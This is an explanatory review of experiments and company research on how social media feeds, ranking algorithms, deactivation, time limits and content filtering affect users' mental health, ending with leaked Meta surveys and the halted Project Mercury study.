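In a similar experiment during the 2020 American election, Meta and academics moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users then spent substantially less time on the platforms.

The chronological feed changed what users saw in ways that could have affected their mood. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), it almost halved uncivil content on Facebook but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Neither change was statistically significant on Instagram.

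The experiment, however, was about politics. The hypotheses Iyer lists concern polarisation, knowledge of the election and political participation, and none of the listed hypotheses or results is about well-being. We can't infer anything about depression from the lack of a political effect, since a feed could make people miserable without changing their opinions.

A related experiment in the same project, in which people deactivated their accounts, included questions about happiness, depression and anxiety. If the people with chronological feeds answered the same questions, the researchers may already have the data to estimate how ranking affects mood. With 10,000 people in each group, they could detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations even without adjusting for how people felt at the start.

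### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Few researchers can change a platform's ranking, so most causal studies examine whether people use a platform at all. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used these dates to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

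Facebook's arrival increased symptoms of poor mental health, especially depression. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at 0.085 standard deviations. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health was harming their academic work. Those at greatest risk of mental illness used mental health services more, which suggests that the change was not only in how students answered questionnaires.

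Ranking can't have caused this harm, because Facebook did not yet have a news feed. Braghieri and colleagues found signs that the harm came from unfavourable social comparisons, the same mechanism that Mandile proposes for Instagram's algorithm. Students could evidently make such comparisons without an algorithm choosing posts. Ranking might still make these comparisons more frequent or more painful, but a study of Facebook's arrival can't show by how much.

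### Paying people to deactivate

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media. Before the 2020 election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

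At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. The table shows the effect of staying off each platform.

| Effect of deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in overall emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Improvement in happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Improvement in depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
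| Improvement in anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Less time on the platform per day | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Less time on all phone apps per day | 9 minutes | no clear change |

These effects are small, equivalent on average to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues cite a review of psychological treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, that improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook produced a little over a fifth of that improvement. The Instagram result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. The improvement in depression alone was significant only for Facebook.

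Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram. Their emotional state improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.062), though the pattern fits common fears about Instagram and girls. People over 35 benefited more from leaving Facebook than younger people did.

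Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, so the participants may have been unusual. They also knew whether they had deactivated, which could have influenced their answers. In an earlier experiment cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections improved well-being slightly more, by 0.09 SD.

### Why access effects don't isolate ranking

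People who deactivate Instagram lose its ranked feed, but also their friends' photos, private messages, advertisements, likes and a habit that fills spare moments. Any of these could affect their mood. Some may be beneficial and offset the harm from others, so deactivating shows only their combined effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues make this argument partly because they found in their own experiment that hiding toxic posts made people's symptoms worse.

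Deactivation studies can underestimate the harm from ranking, so the effect of access doesn't necessarily set an upper limit on the effect of ranking. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use and found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their content. If ranking lowered mood by 0.10 SD on every app, and people who left one ranked feed spent just as long on others, deactivation would not reveal that harm, because they would still be exposed to ranking for as long as before.

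The study on X comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. If a ranked feed on X did as much harm as having a Facebook account (0.060 SD), the study's larger experiment, in which people switched ranking off, would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it, and its smaller one about 40%. If ranking did half as much harm, the larger experiment's chance would have been about 30%. The X results are therefore evidence against a harm as large as the Facebook effect, at least among adults who switch ranking off, but not against one half that size.

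Switching people to a chronological feed also reduces the time they spend on the platform. Iyer reports that participants in Meta's experiment moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. If their mood had improved, the cause could have been either seeing different posts or spending less time on Facebook. To separate the two, researchers could form four groups, with ranked or chronological feeds and with or without a daily time limit. If ranking harms people mainly by keeping them online, its effect should be much smaller in the groups with a time limit.

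### Limits on daily use

Experiments with time limits have found both large benefits and none. Michigan Public (2025) describes a study in which young adults cut their use of five social media apps from about two hours a day to about 30 minutes for a week. Their symptoms of depression fell by 24%, anxiety by 16% and insomnia by 14.5%. If their average depression score was 6 with an SD of 6, a 24% drop would be about 0.24 SD, four times the effect of leaving Facebook.

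But *Social media detox and youth mental health* compared the same people before and after the detox, with no group randomly assigned to carry on as usual. People often volunteer for such a study when they are feeling worse than normal, and many would have improved anyway. They may also have expected a "detox" to help. Most participants had too few symptoms for a diagnosis at the start, so the study can't show that a week off treats clinical depression.

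Randomised studies have been less encouraging. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four attempts to repeat a well-known 2018 experiment. In that experiment, limiting three apps to ten minutes a day each reduced loneliness among students, and reduced depression among those who began with severe symptoms. In the first three attempts to repeat it, researchers randomly chose some of 644 people under 30 and asked them to limit their social media use, usually to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. They felt no better than those without a limit.

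Participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes during even one week. The fourth study gave 229 people a limit of one hour a day and sent daily reminders, but only two met the target every day.

These studies therefore show that asking people to cut down doesn't work well, but they don't rule out a benefit from cutting down. If keeping to the limit improved well-being by 0.3 SD and 10% of people managed it, the average benefit across everyone asked would be 0.03 SD. Even with all 644 participants in two equal groups, the researchers could reliably have detected only an effect of about 0.22 SD or more, before adjusting for how people felt at the start.

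Limits on social media use may work better for people who are already struggling. In *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study in which young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety became less lonely when they limited their use to an hour a day. They benefited equally however often they compared themselves with others. If social comparison were the main source of the harm, those who did it more often would probably have benefited more.

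Studies that limit time on an app can't isolate the effect of ranking. Someone who spends 30 minutes on TikTok instead of two hours sees fewer videos, but the algorithm still chooses all of them. The videos may even be less varied, because the user stops scrolling before reaching the rest.

### When friends stay online

Nearly all these experiments changed the behaviour of scattered individuals while their friends carried on as before. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that such experiments can't settle whether social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012, because that question concerns a whole generation joining at once.

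Suppose, for example, that Ines uses an app that everyone in her class has. Her own use adds 0.10 SD to her symptoms, and her classmates' use adds another 0.05 SD, perhaps because they have become more anxious and less interested in meeting up. Quitting alone would lower her symptoms by 0.10 SD, but missing plans and jokes would raise them by 0.06 SD, so an experiment would record a benefit of 0.04 SD. If the whole class quit, her symptoms would fall by 0.15 SD, almost four times as much.

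Teenagers in a British trial described this kind of exclusion. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the British government, examined how 13- to 17-year-olds experienced restrictions on social media. According to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, 309 households took part for a month. Each teenager had a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or no social media apps. All three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, but many teenagers felt cut off from their friends. Those who lost the apps completely had the greatest gains in focus and family time but also the worst social and emotional difficulties.

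Felton also notes that the experiments mostly study people who quit after years of use, whereas a generation's decline would have begun when teenagers joined. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she deletes the app. Felton adds that the experiments tend to last a few weeks, while the benefits of quitting could grow over several years or fade as people get used to it.

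The same objections apply to experiments on ranking. A person who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes, and the ranking of other users' feeds still affects who sees her posts. Iyer notes that Meta's academic partners suggested ranking may still have influenced participants with chronological feeds through what their friends shared. An experiment on individuals can't measure what would happen if a platform turned ranking off for everyone.

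Instagram changed the feed for everyone, so Mandile's estimate can include effects that spread between users. It may still miss some effects that spread to non-users. If the ranked feed made Instagram users more anxious and they upset classmates who didn't use Instagram, both groups' mental health would worsen, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

But the argument shows only that group effects could be large. Facebook reached whole colleges at once, and the estimated harm there (0.085 SD) was no larger than the 0.09 SD gain from individuals leaving Facebook in 2018. This suggests that group effects were modest, although the comparison is rough because Facebook had changed greatly between the two studies, which also measured different things.

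Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in young people's mental health social media can explain. Allcott and colleagues note that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram for five weeks had an effect about 17% as large on people of that age, but they caution that such a short break from one app can't show how much the app contributed to a 15-year trend. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that the harm to adolescents is so widespread that social media must have contributed to the trend. Felton argues that this is possible but doesn't endorse it, and points out that economic problems have plausibly harmed teenagers too.

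Felton recommends experiments that randomise whole groups, such as schools, which need far more participants. Pupils at one school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than a person chosen at random would. With *m* pupils per school and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group when researchers randomise individuals. If they randomise whole schools instead, with 200 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 within schools, they need about 5 times as many, or about 7,800 pupils from 39 schools per group.

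Governments could make such comparisons easier by introducing restrictions in some places before others. Makarin and Mandile (2025), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, recommend measures that help parents act together, such as banning smartphones in schools, because a child then doesn't have to give up social media alone. They also urge caution, since people value these platforms for reasons that addiction only partly explains. A school ban would test the effect of access to social media rather than the effect of ranking. To test ranking across a peer group, a platform would have to give every pupil at some randomly chosen schools a chronological feed and leave feeds at other schools unchanged.

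## Changing what the feed shows

Switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one replaces most of what they see, so a trial that does this can't show which posts caused any effect. Researchers can narrow down the cause by hiding, adding or moving one type of post while people keep using the platform.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook ran the first very large experiment of this kind for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Emotional contagion means catching other people's moods, often without noticing.

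The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For one group, Facebook hid some posts from friends that contained a positive word from the LIWC dictionary, and for another, it hid some that contained a negative word. Depending on the person, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so each group had its own control group, for which Facebook hid a matching number of posts at random.

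The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative words in every 10,000. People who saw fewer negative posts used 7 fewer negative words and 6 more positive ones. None of these effects was larger than 0.02 standard deviations (SD). The experiment could detect effects this small only because about 155,000 people in each group posted that week, enough to pick up a difference of 0.01 SD.

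Hiding friends' cheerful posts made people's own posts slightly gloomier. If cheerful posts mainly caused envy, hiding them should have had the opposite effect. But the words people post are a weak measure of mood. Someone whose feed is full of condolences may hold back a joke out of tact, whatever her mood. Mood can also change without affecting what people post. If the correlation between mood and word choice is 0.1, a 0.2 SD change in mood would change word choice by only 0.02 SD. The result is therefore consistent with no change in mood, but also with a change ten times as large, in SD, as the measured change in word choice.

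The paper became notorious because nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Journalists then found that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had not reviewed the study in advance as research on human subjects because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal printed an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, and Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. Academics who want to alter feeds now mostly recruit volunteers and use browser extensions. This doesn't require a platform's cooperation, but the samples are much smaller.

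### Moving hostile political posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension made these posts more or less prominent. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

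In an earlier preprint, the researchers also reported that seeing more of these posts immediately increased negative emotions such as anger and sadness. Participants in the 2023 Twitter audit described similar feelings, but they were comparing posts that the ranking had already selected. In this experiment, random assignment makes it much more likely that the posts caused the feelings. But ten days is too short to show an effect on depression.

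### Five new rankings and one with more news

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment that slightly reduced hostility between American parties, lasted much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, and also measured well-being. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. Their browser extension re-ranked Facebook, X and Reddit on the computers of 9,386 people. Each person saw either one of the five rankings or the platform's usual one.

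Participants completed the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They also reported whether, on each platform, they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean a worse result.

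| Ranking | Change to the feed | Well-being | Experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic posts down | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | 0.013 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 |
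| Add News | Added news posts, up to 15% of the feed | −0.016 | −0.068 |
| All five together | | −0.003 | −0.038 |

None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being. Experiences became slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Add News comes closest to testing whether more news in a feed harms people. It added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics that had already appeared in the user's feed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on well-being runs from −0.07 to 0.04 SD, so a large average harm is unlikely.

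But the change was small. On the computers the researchers could observe, participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. If 15% of that time went to added news, they saw little more than a minute of it a day. The extension could not alter what they saw on their phones. The posts also came from reliable outlets and were not chosen for being negative. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about someone who reads about disasters for an hour every night.

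The worse experiences could be an early sign of harm, or just a sign of irritation. Stray and colleagues point out that negative news can upset people, and that the new posts came from accounts participants didn't follow and may have replaced posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had not tested the rankings on users beforehand, and that more news about political opponents may be "just kind of a downer". The researchers also used a question in people's feeds to ask whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect, but received too few answers to rule one out.

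### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of depression and anxiety. They used an extension like the one from the 2022 experiment, which found that hiding toxic posts reduced engagement but did not measure these symptoms.

The researchers recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, in one wave before the 2024 election and another in the summer of 2025. Their advertisements promised a better social media experience without revealing what the extension did. The extension hid toxic posts and comments for 60% of participants, hid posts and comments at random for 20%, and hid nothing for the other 20%. As in 2022, the toxicity score estimated the share of raters who would call a text toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.33. For half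 of the toxicity group, it also hid posts that portrayed others as inferior or as outsiders.

The filter removed almost all toxic material on the computers where people had installed it. Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the toxicity group saw. The platforms did not detectably change how much toxic material they supplied.

After six weeks, the 664 people in the main analysis completed the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 again. The table compares those who had toxic posts hidden with both control groups combined.

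| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety symptoms combined | +0.15 SD |
| PHQ-8 score for depression (0 to 24) | +0.9 points |
| GAD-7 score for anxiety (0 to 21) | +0.7 points |
| Share of people scoring 10 or more on either | +9.3 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD |
| Anger | no clear change |

The depressive symptoms that increased most were poor sleep, low mood and feeling like a failure. The researchers' headline figure for people who crossed a threshold is higher, at 12.1 percentage points, because their rescaling of the PHQ-8 lowers its cut-off from 10 to 9. With the usual cut-off, the increase in probable depression alone was 6.8 points and just missed statistical significance.

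An effect of 0.15 SD is large for such a minor change to a feed. The harm is two and a half times as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook for five weeks, and about half as large as the benefit another trial found for an AI therapy app used for up to six months.

### Whether the harm is real

Several features of the experiment make the result hard to dismiss. The researchers registered the main outcomes in advance and, if anything, expected mental health to improve. When the analysis is run exactly as registered, symptoms are 0.12 SD higher, or 0.14 SD higher if everyone who completed the survey is included. Results were similar in the two waves, one during an election campaign and one outside it. Twelve weeks after the start, symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher, although fewer people answered that survey.

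But the sample was small. The researchers had aimed for about 2,578 participants, recruited 1,394, and lost about half of those before the six-week survey. Similar shares of each group dropped out, which makes dropout less likely to explain the result. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, an experiment this size would produce a significant result about one time in six, and any significant estimate would be at least 0.10 SD. The harm could therefore be real but much smaller than 0.15 SD.

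The estimated effect of hiding toxic posts also depends on the comparison group. Hiding them raised symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with hiding random posts. But people who had random posts hidden ended with symptoms 0.08 SD lower than people with untouched feeds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.20 suggests that hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by roughly 0.12 SD compared with an untouched feed, which is the relevant comparison for a platform deciding whether to filter.

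The random-hiding group tested whether hiding posts upsets people regardless of what the posts contain. The results suggest it doesn't, although the groups were imperfectly matched because the extension hid about 6% of posts and comments in that group and about 8% in the toxicity group. People in the toxicity group were also no more likely than the others to report that their social media experience had changed, so they probably hadn't worked out what the extension was doing.

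A more serious problem is that people whose feeds contained more toxic posts were not harmed more, though they should have been if losing those posts caused the symptoms. The effect was 0.02 SD smaller for each extra SD of toxicity in the original feed (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). The researchers did find signs of greater harm among people who saw more posts in total, but they treat this finding as descriptive, not causal.

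The larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not confirm the smaller experiment's result. Its ranking that moved toxic posts down had almost no effect on well-being, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06 SD. The two results could both be right, because the filter removed posts, whereas the ranking left them further down the feed for anyone who kept scrolling. The ranking also promoted constructive posts, and the WHO-5 measures good feelings instead of symptoms.

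Both experiments changed only what people saw on computers. In the toxicity experiment, participants did about 60% to 67% of their browsing on each platform on a computer, and they still saw toxic posts on their phones. If toxic posts do protect people's mental health, hiding them on phones as well might do more harm. But most people, including most teenagers, don't use social media mainly on a computer, and the average participant was 41.

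### Loneliness as an explanation

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people felt worse because the filter removed part of their social life. An angry argument between friends shows what those friends care about, and reading it can feel like taking part.

The rise in loneliness and the differences between users both fit this account. The effect on symptoms was 0.11 SD larger for each SD increase in the share of the feed that came from ordinary people instead of public figures and organisations. The effect was about 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussions centre on topics more than personal ties.

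The loneliness result is much weaker evidence than the main one. It comes from 171 people in the second wave. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after symptoms had worsened in the first wave, and they accidentally left out one of the three standard questions, about feeling isolated. When people from the first wave answered the questions at twelve weeks, those with toxic posts hidden were only 0.07 SD lonelier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the two waves combined, the difference is 0.21 SD.

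If loneliness explained the whole rise in symptoms, each extra SD of loneliness would have to add about 0.7 SD of symptoms, based on the combined figure. That would be a very strong effect. The symptoms may also have come first, because depression makes people feel cut off and the same survey measured both.

The researchers also found larger effects among Democrats and Republicans (0.19 and 0.16 SD) than among independents (0.03 SD), and larger effects among people who saw the other party as evil or less than human. When they could tell which side a toxic political post favoured, it was usually the user's own, so the filter may have hidden posts by people's allies. But politics can explain only part of the effect on Facebook, where 9% of toxic posts were political. On X, the share was 25% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans.

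Another possible explanation is that the filter made the feed less entertaining. At a threshold of 0.33, it hid posts that up to two-thirds of raters would not call toxic. These could include crude jokes and swearing between friends, and in the team's earlier research people found a post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. A third possible explanation is that seeing other people behave badly lets users feel virtuous by comparison. Participants' view of themselves relative to others fell by 0.19 SD, but the drop was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes.

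A useful follow-up would hide a different type of post from each group. One group would not see hateful posts, another would not see posts with swearing, and a third would not see hostile arguments among people they know. If the third group became lonelier and the first did not, the social explanation would be much more convincing.

### Toxic posts and bad news

The filter targeted toxic posts rather than bad news, so it would have removed an insult under a holiday photo but left a polite report of an earthquake. Toxic posts and bad news overlap mainly in angry political posts.

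The toxicity experiment therefore can't show that hiding bad news would make people lonelier or more depressed. Some of the reasoning might also apply to bad news, since people follow grim events together and someone who missed them might feel left out. But people learn less about their friends from a stranger's report of a flood abroad than from an argument between those friends, so by the researchers' account, losing the report should matter less.

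A direct test would hide polite but distressing news from a random half of users for several weeks, then measure everyone's depressive symptoms with the PHQ-8. The Facebook experiment hid friends' posts with negative words but measured only what people wrote. Add News increased the amount of news without making it more negative.

Even for toxic posts, the result doesn't mean platforms should stop moderating. The experiment measured only people who read the posts, not the people attacked in them, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that reducing online hatred reduces hate crimes offline. They suggest covering toxic posts with a click-through warning, letting users set their own thresholds, and filtering friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures. They have not tested whether any of these would avoid the harm.

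### Rankings that respond to distress

Other researchers want feeds to change when a user is struggling. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid, which adjusts the scores of an existing recommender:

new score = max(0, *r* − α*v*ρ + β*v*τ)

Here *r* is the original score, *v* is the user's current vulnerability from 0 (stable) to 1 (in crisis), ρ is how risky the item is and τ is how comforting it is. The weights α and β set how strongly the system penalises risk and rewards comfort.

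Suppose both weights are 0.2, as in the main test. A bleak thriller has an original score of 0.60, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.2. A comedy has an original score of 0.45, a risk of 0.1 and a comfort value of 0.8. For a stable user, the scores stay the same and the thriller ranks first. For a user in crisis, the thriller falls to 0.48 and the comedy rises to 0.59, so the comedy ranks first.

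Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the formula on an old collection of film ratings, without showing recommendations to anyone. They used a language model to estimate each film's risk and comfort from its title, genres and synopsis. The model classified *Copycat*, a film about a serial killer, as harmful and *Toy Story* as therapeutic. The researchers then simulated every user moving gradually into a crisis. Harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations at first and none once vulnerability reached 0.56.

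This success was close to guaranteed, because the researchers used the same model's judgements to penalise films in the formula and then to count the harmful ones. The test can't show whether those films would hurt anyone or whether comedies would help. Accuracy also fell by more than the "slight" loss that the researchers describe. At the highest vulnerability, a standard measure of how well the recommendations matched users' real ratings fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150.

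RankAid also relies on other software to identify vulnerable users, and such software misses many depressed people and flags many healthy ones. These errors may matter less than they would in a diagnosis, since a few extra comedies do a healthy person little harm. But a mistake could also hide news that someone needs, or posts by other people with the same illness.

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to infer distress from behaviour. The system ranks posts by engagement while the user seems well. If negative emotions persist for about three days, it switches to reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward combines engagement with signs of emotional recovery.

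The researchers report better recovery with little loss of engagement, but they tested the system only on 1,000 simulated users watching 1,000 simulated videos over 30 days. They also defined emotions by engagement. Simulated users counted as happy if they interacted a lot and watched steadily, stressed if they scrolled a lot but watched little, and disappointed if they barely engaged. With these definitions, a system that keeps people watching will appear to improve their mood, and a real person who watches sad videos late into the night could count as happy.

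### Safer suggestions for people with anorexia

Ramírez-Cifuentes, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing contact recommendation in social platforms through mental health awareness*, came closer to a real test by involving clinicians, as well as volunteers in the last stages of treatment for anorexia. They wanted to change which accounts Twitter suggests to people with the illness, who often follow others with the same unhealthy habits. A normal recommender picks accounts with similar interests and connections, so it suggests more people with those habits.

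Their system is meant for people who have begun to recognise they have a problem but haven't started treatment. It scores each account by shared interests and connections, as usual, then lowers the score if the account seems likely to be harmful. It also reserves some places for recovery centres and others who offer support. These changes raised the percentage of harmless accounts among the suggestions by 55%. Precision, which reflects how well the suggestions matched what users would want to follow, fell from 0.58 to 0.41.

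The volunteers were willing to follow harmless accounts, which suggests that people would not necessarily ignore a safer system. But the volunteers were further into recovery than the people the system is meant for, who might choose differently. The software for finding those people was trained on only 56 examples. The researchers also did not set out to measure whether following safer accounts helps people get better.

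The system also treats other people with untreated anorexia as harmful contacts. This makes sense if they share tips for losing weight, but some may be a user's only friends who understand the illness. If hiding friends' toxic posts does make people lonely, steering someone away from others with anorexia could make them lonely too. A trial should therefore measure loneliness as well as eating disorder symptoms.

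### Asking users what they want

Ranking by stated preference doesn't require diagnosing anyone. Researchers have tested it more with real people than RankAid or the emotion-aware system, but only on how those people judge posts. Neither the Twitter audit nor the study that built feeds from interviews followed people for weeks to see whether their symptoms changed. Kelly and Sharot's mood labels changed which pages people chose, but their experiment didn't test for a lasting benefit either.

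A longer test may soon be easier to run. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source recommendation software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create their own feeds. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen group a feed based on stated preferences, then compare their PHQ-8 scores with those of people using an engagement-ranked feed.

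A gentler feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32.

### Sleep reminders that kept people up

Offline tests like RankAid's assume that the recommender stays the same when designers add a safeguard, but a real recommender learns from how people respond to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this learning apparently defeated the safeguard's purpose.

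A large short-video platform wanted people to stop watching late at night. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted short videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly chose which users got the promotion, and their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% compared with users who did not get it. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

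Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. Suppose the system wrongly estimates that Jonas dislikes celebrity videos and shows him only one a week. Even if he watches it to the end, one video is too little evidence to change the estimate. The campaign then shows him twenty, and he finishes twelve. The system now predicts that he likes celebrity videos and keeps recommending them after the reminders stop, so his feed becomes harder to put down.

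The lasting increase supports this explanation, since the reminders could not hold people's attention after they stopped. But a week of staying up later could also have created a habit, or led people to discover celebrities whom they then searched for. Luo and colleagues therefore examined which kinds of video users received afterwards, and report that the recommender gave more weight to content related to the campaign.

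A feed that offers comforting videos to distressed users could have a similar problem. If they watch these videos eagerly, the recommender may learn to keep them online for longer, so they sleep less. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which fixed penalties on problematic content can also increase long-term harm when users' preferences change.

A platform could try to prevent this by not training its recommender on people's responses to a well-being campaign. Randomly assigning some users to that version of the recommender would also test Luo and colleagues' explanation. If their late-night use still rose and stayed high, the recommender's learning could not be the main cause.

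## What company research and court records show

Only a platform can run such a test on all its users. It also records what each person saw, which outside researchers can at best sample through volunteers. Companies publish little of what they learn this way. Most of the studies below became public through leaks and lawsuits, so a whistleblower, a journalist or an opposing lawyer chose which parts to reveal.

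### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

In 2021 a whistleblower leaked research by Facebook (now Meta), the owner of Instagram. One slide from 2019, published by The Wall Street Journal (2021), read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide summarised answers from girls who already had body image issues. If 30% of girls had these issues, for example, one in three of them would be 10% of all girls.

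*Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a brief in which lawyers for American school districts argue that their case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google should go to trial. The lawyers picked the most damaging passages from Meta's documents, but they give sample sizes and wording that the news reports left out. For example, the "one in three" slide drew on a survey of 22,410 users.

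Another study from 2019 included a survey of 2,503 users and focused on teenagers aged 13 to 17. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Of the teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram, compared with 10% of those who had felt down, sad or depressed.

When the slides leaked, Facebook released a version with notes, where it correctly stressed that the results were participants' subjective perceptions and that the method could not support causal claims. A teenager may blame Instagram for a low mood that began with bad sleep, or fail to notice that Instagram is making her feel worse. The questions also covered Instagram as a whole, so the answers can't separate the effect of ranking from that of friends' photos or comments.

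Some of the researchers were angry about the notes, and one wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus". Another accepted that Facebook had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why the company found it so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences.

Meta also surveyed people about "problematic use". It counted people who felt guilty about using Facebook or unable to control their use, and who also had trouble with sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, if both happened "very often" or "all the time". In 2019, 12.5% of 42,000 people in several countries met this definition. The survey measured loss of control and its consequences, so it can't be used to estimate how many users are depressed.

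### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, called Project Mercury, that could test cause and effect. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The survey company Nielsen would help collect questionnaires and phone data.

According to the school districts' brief, people in a pilot study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, arguing that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, questioned whether such bias could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden its research on cigarettes.

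Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and he accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).

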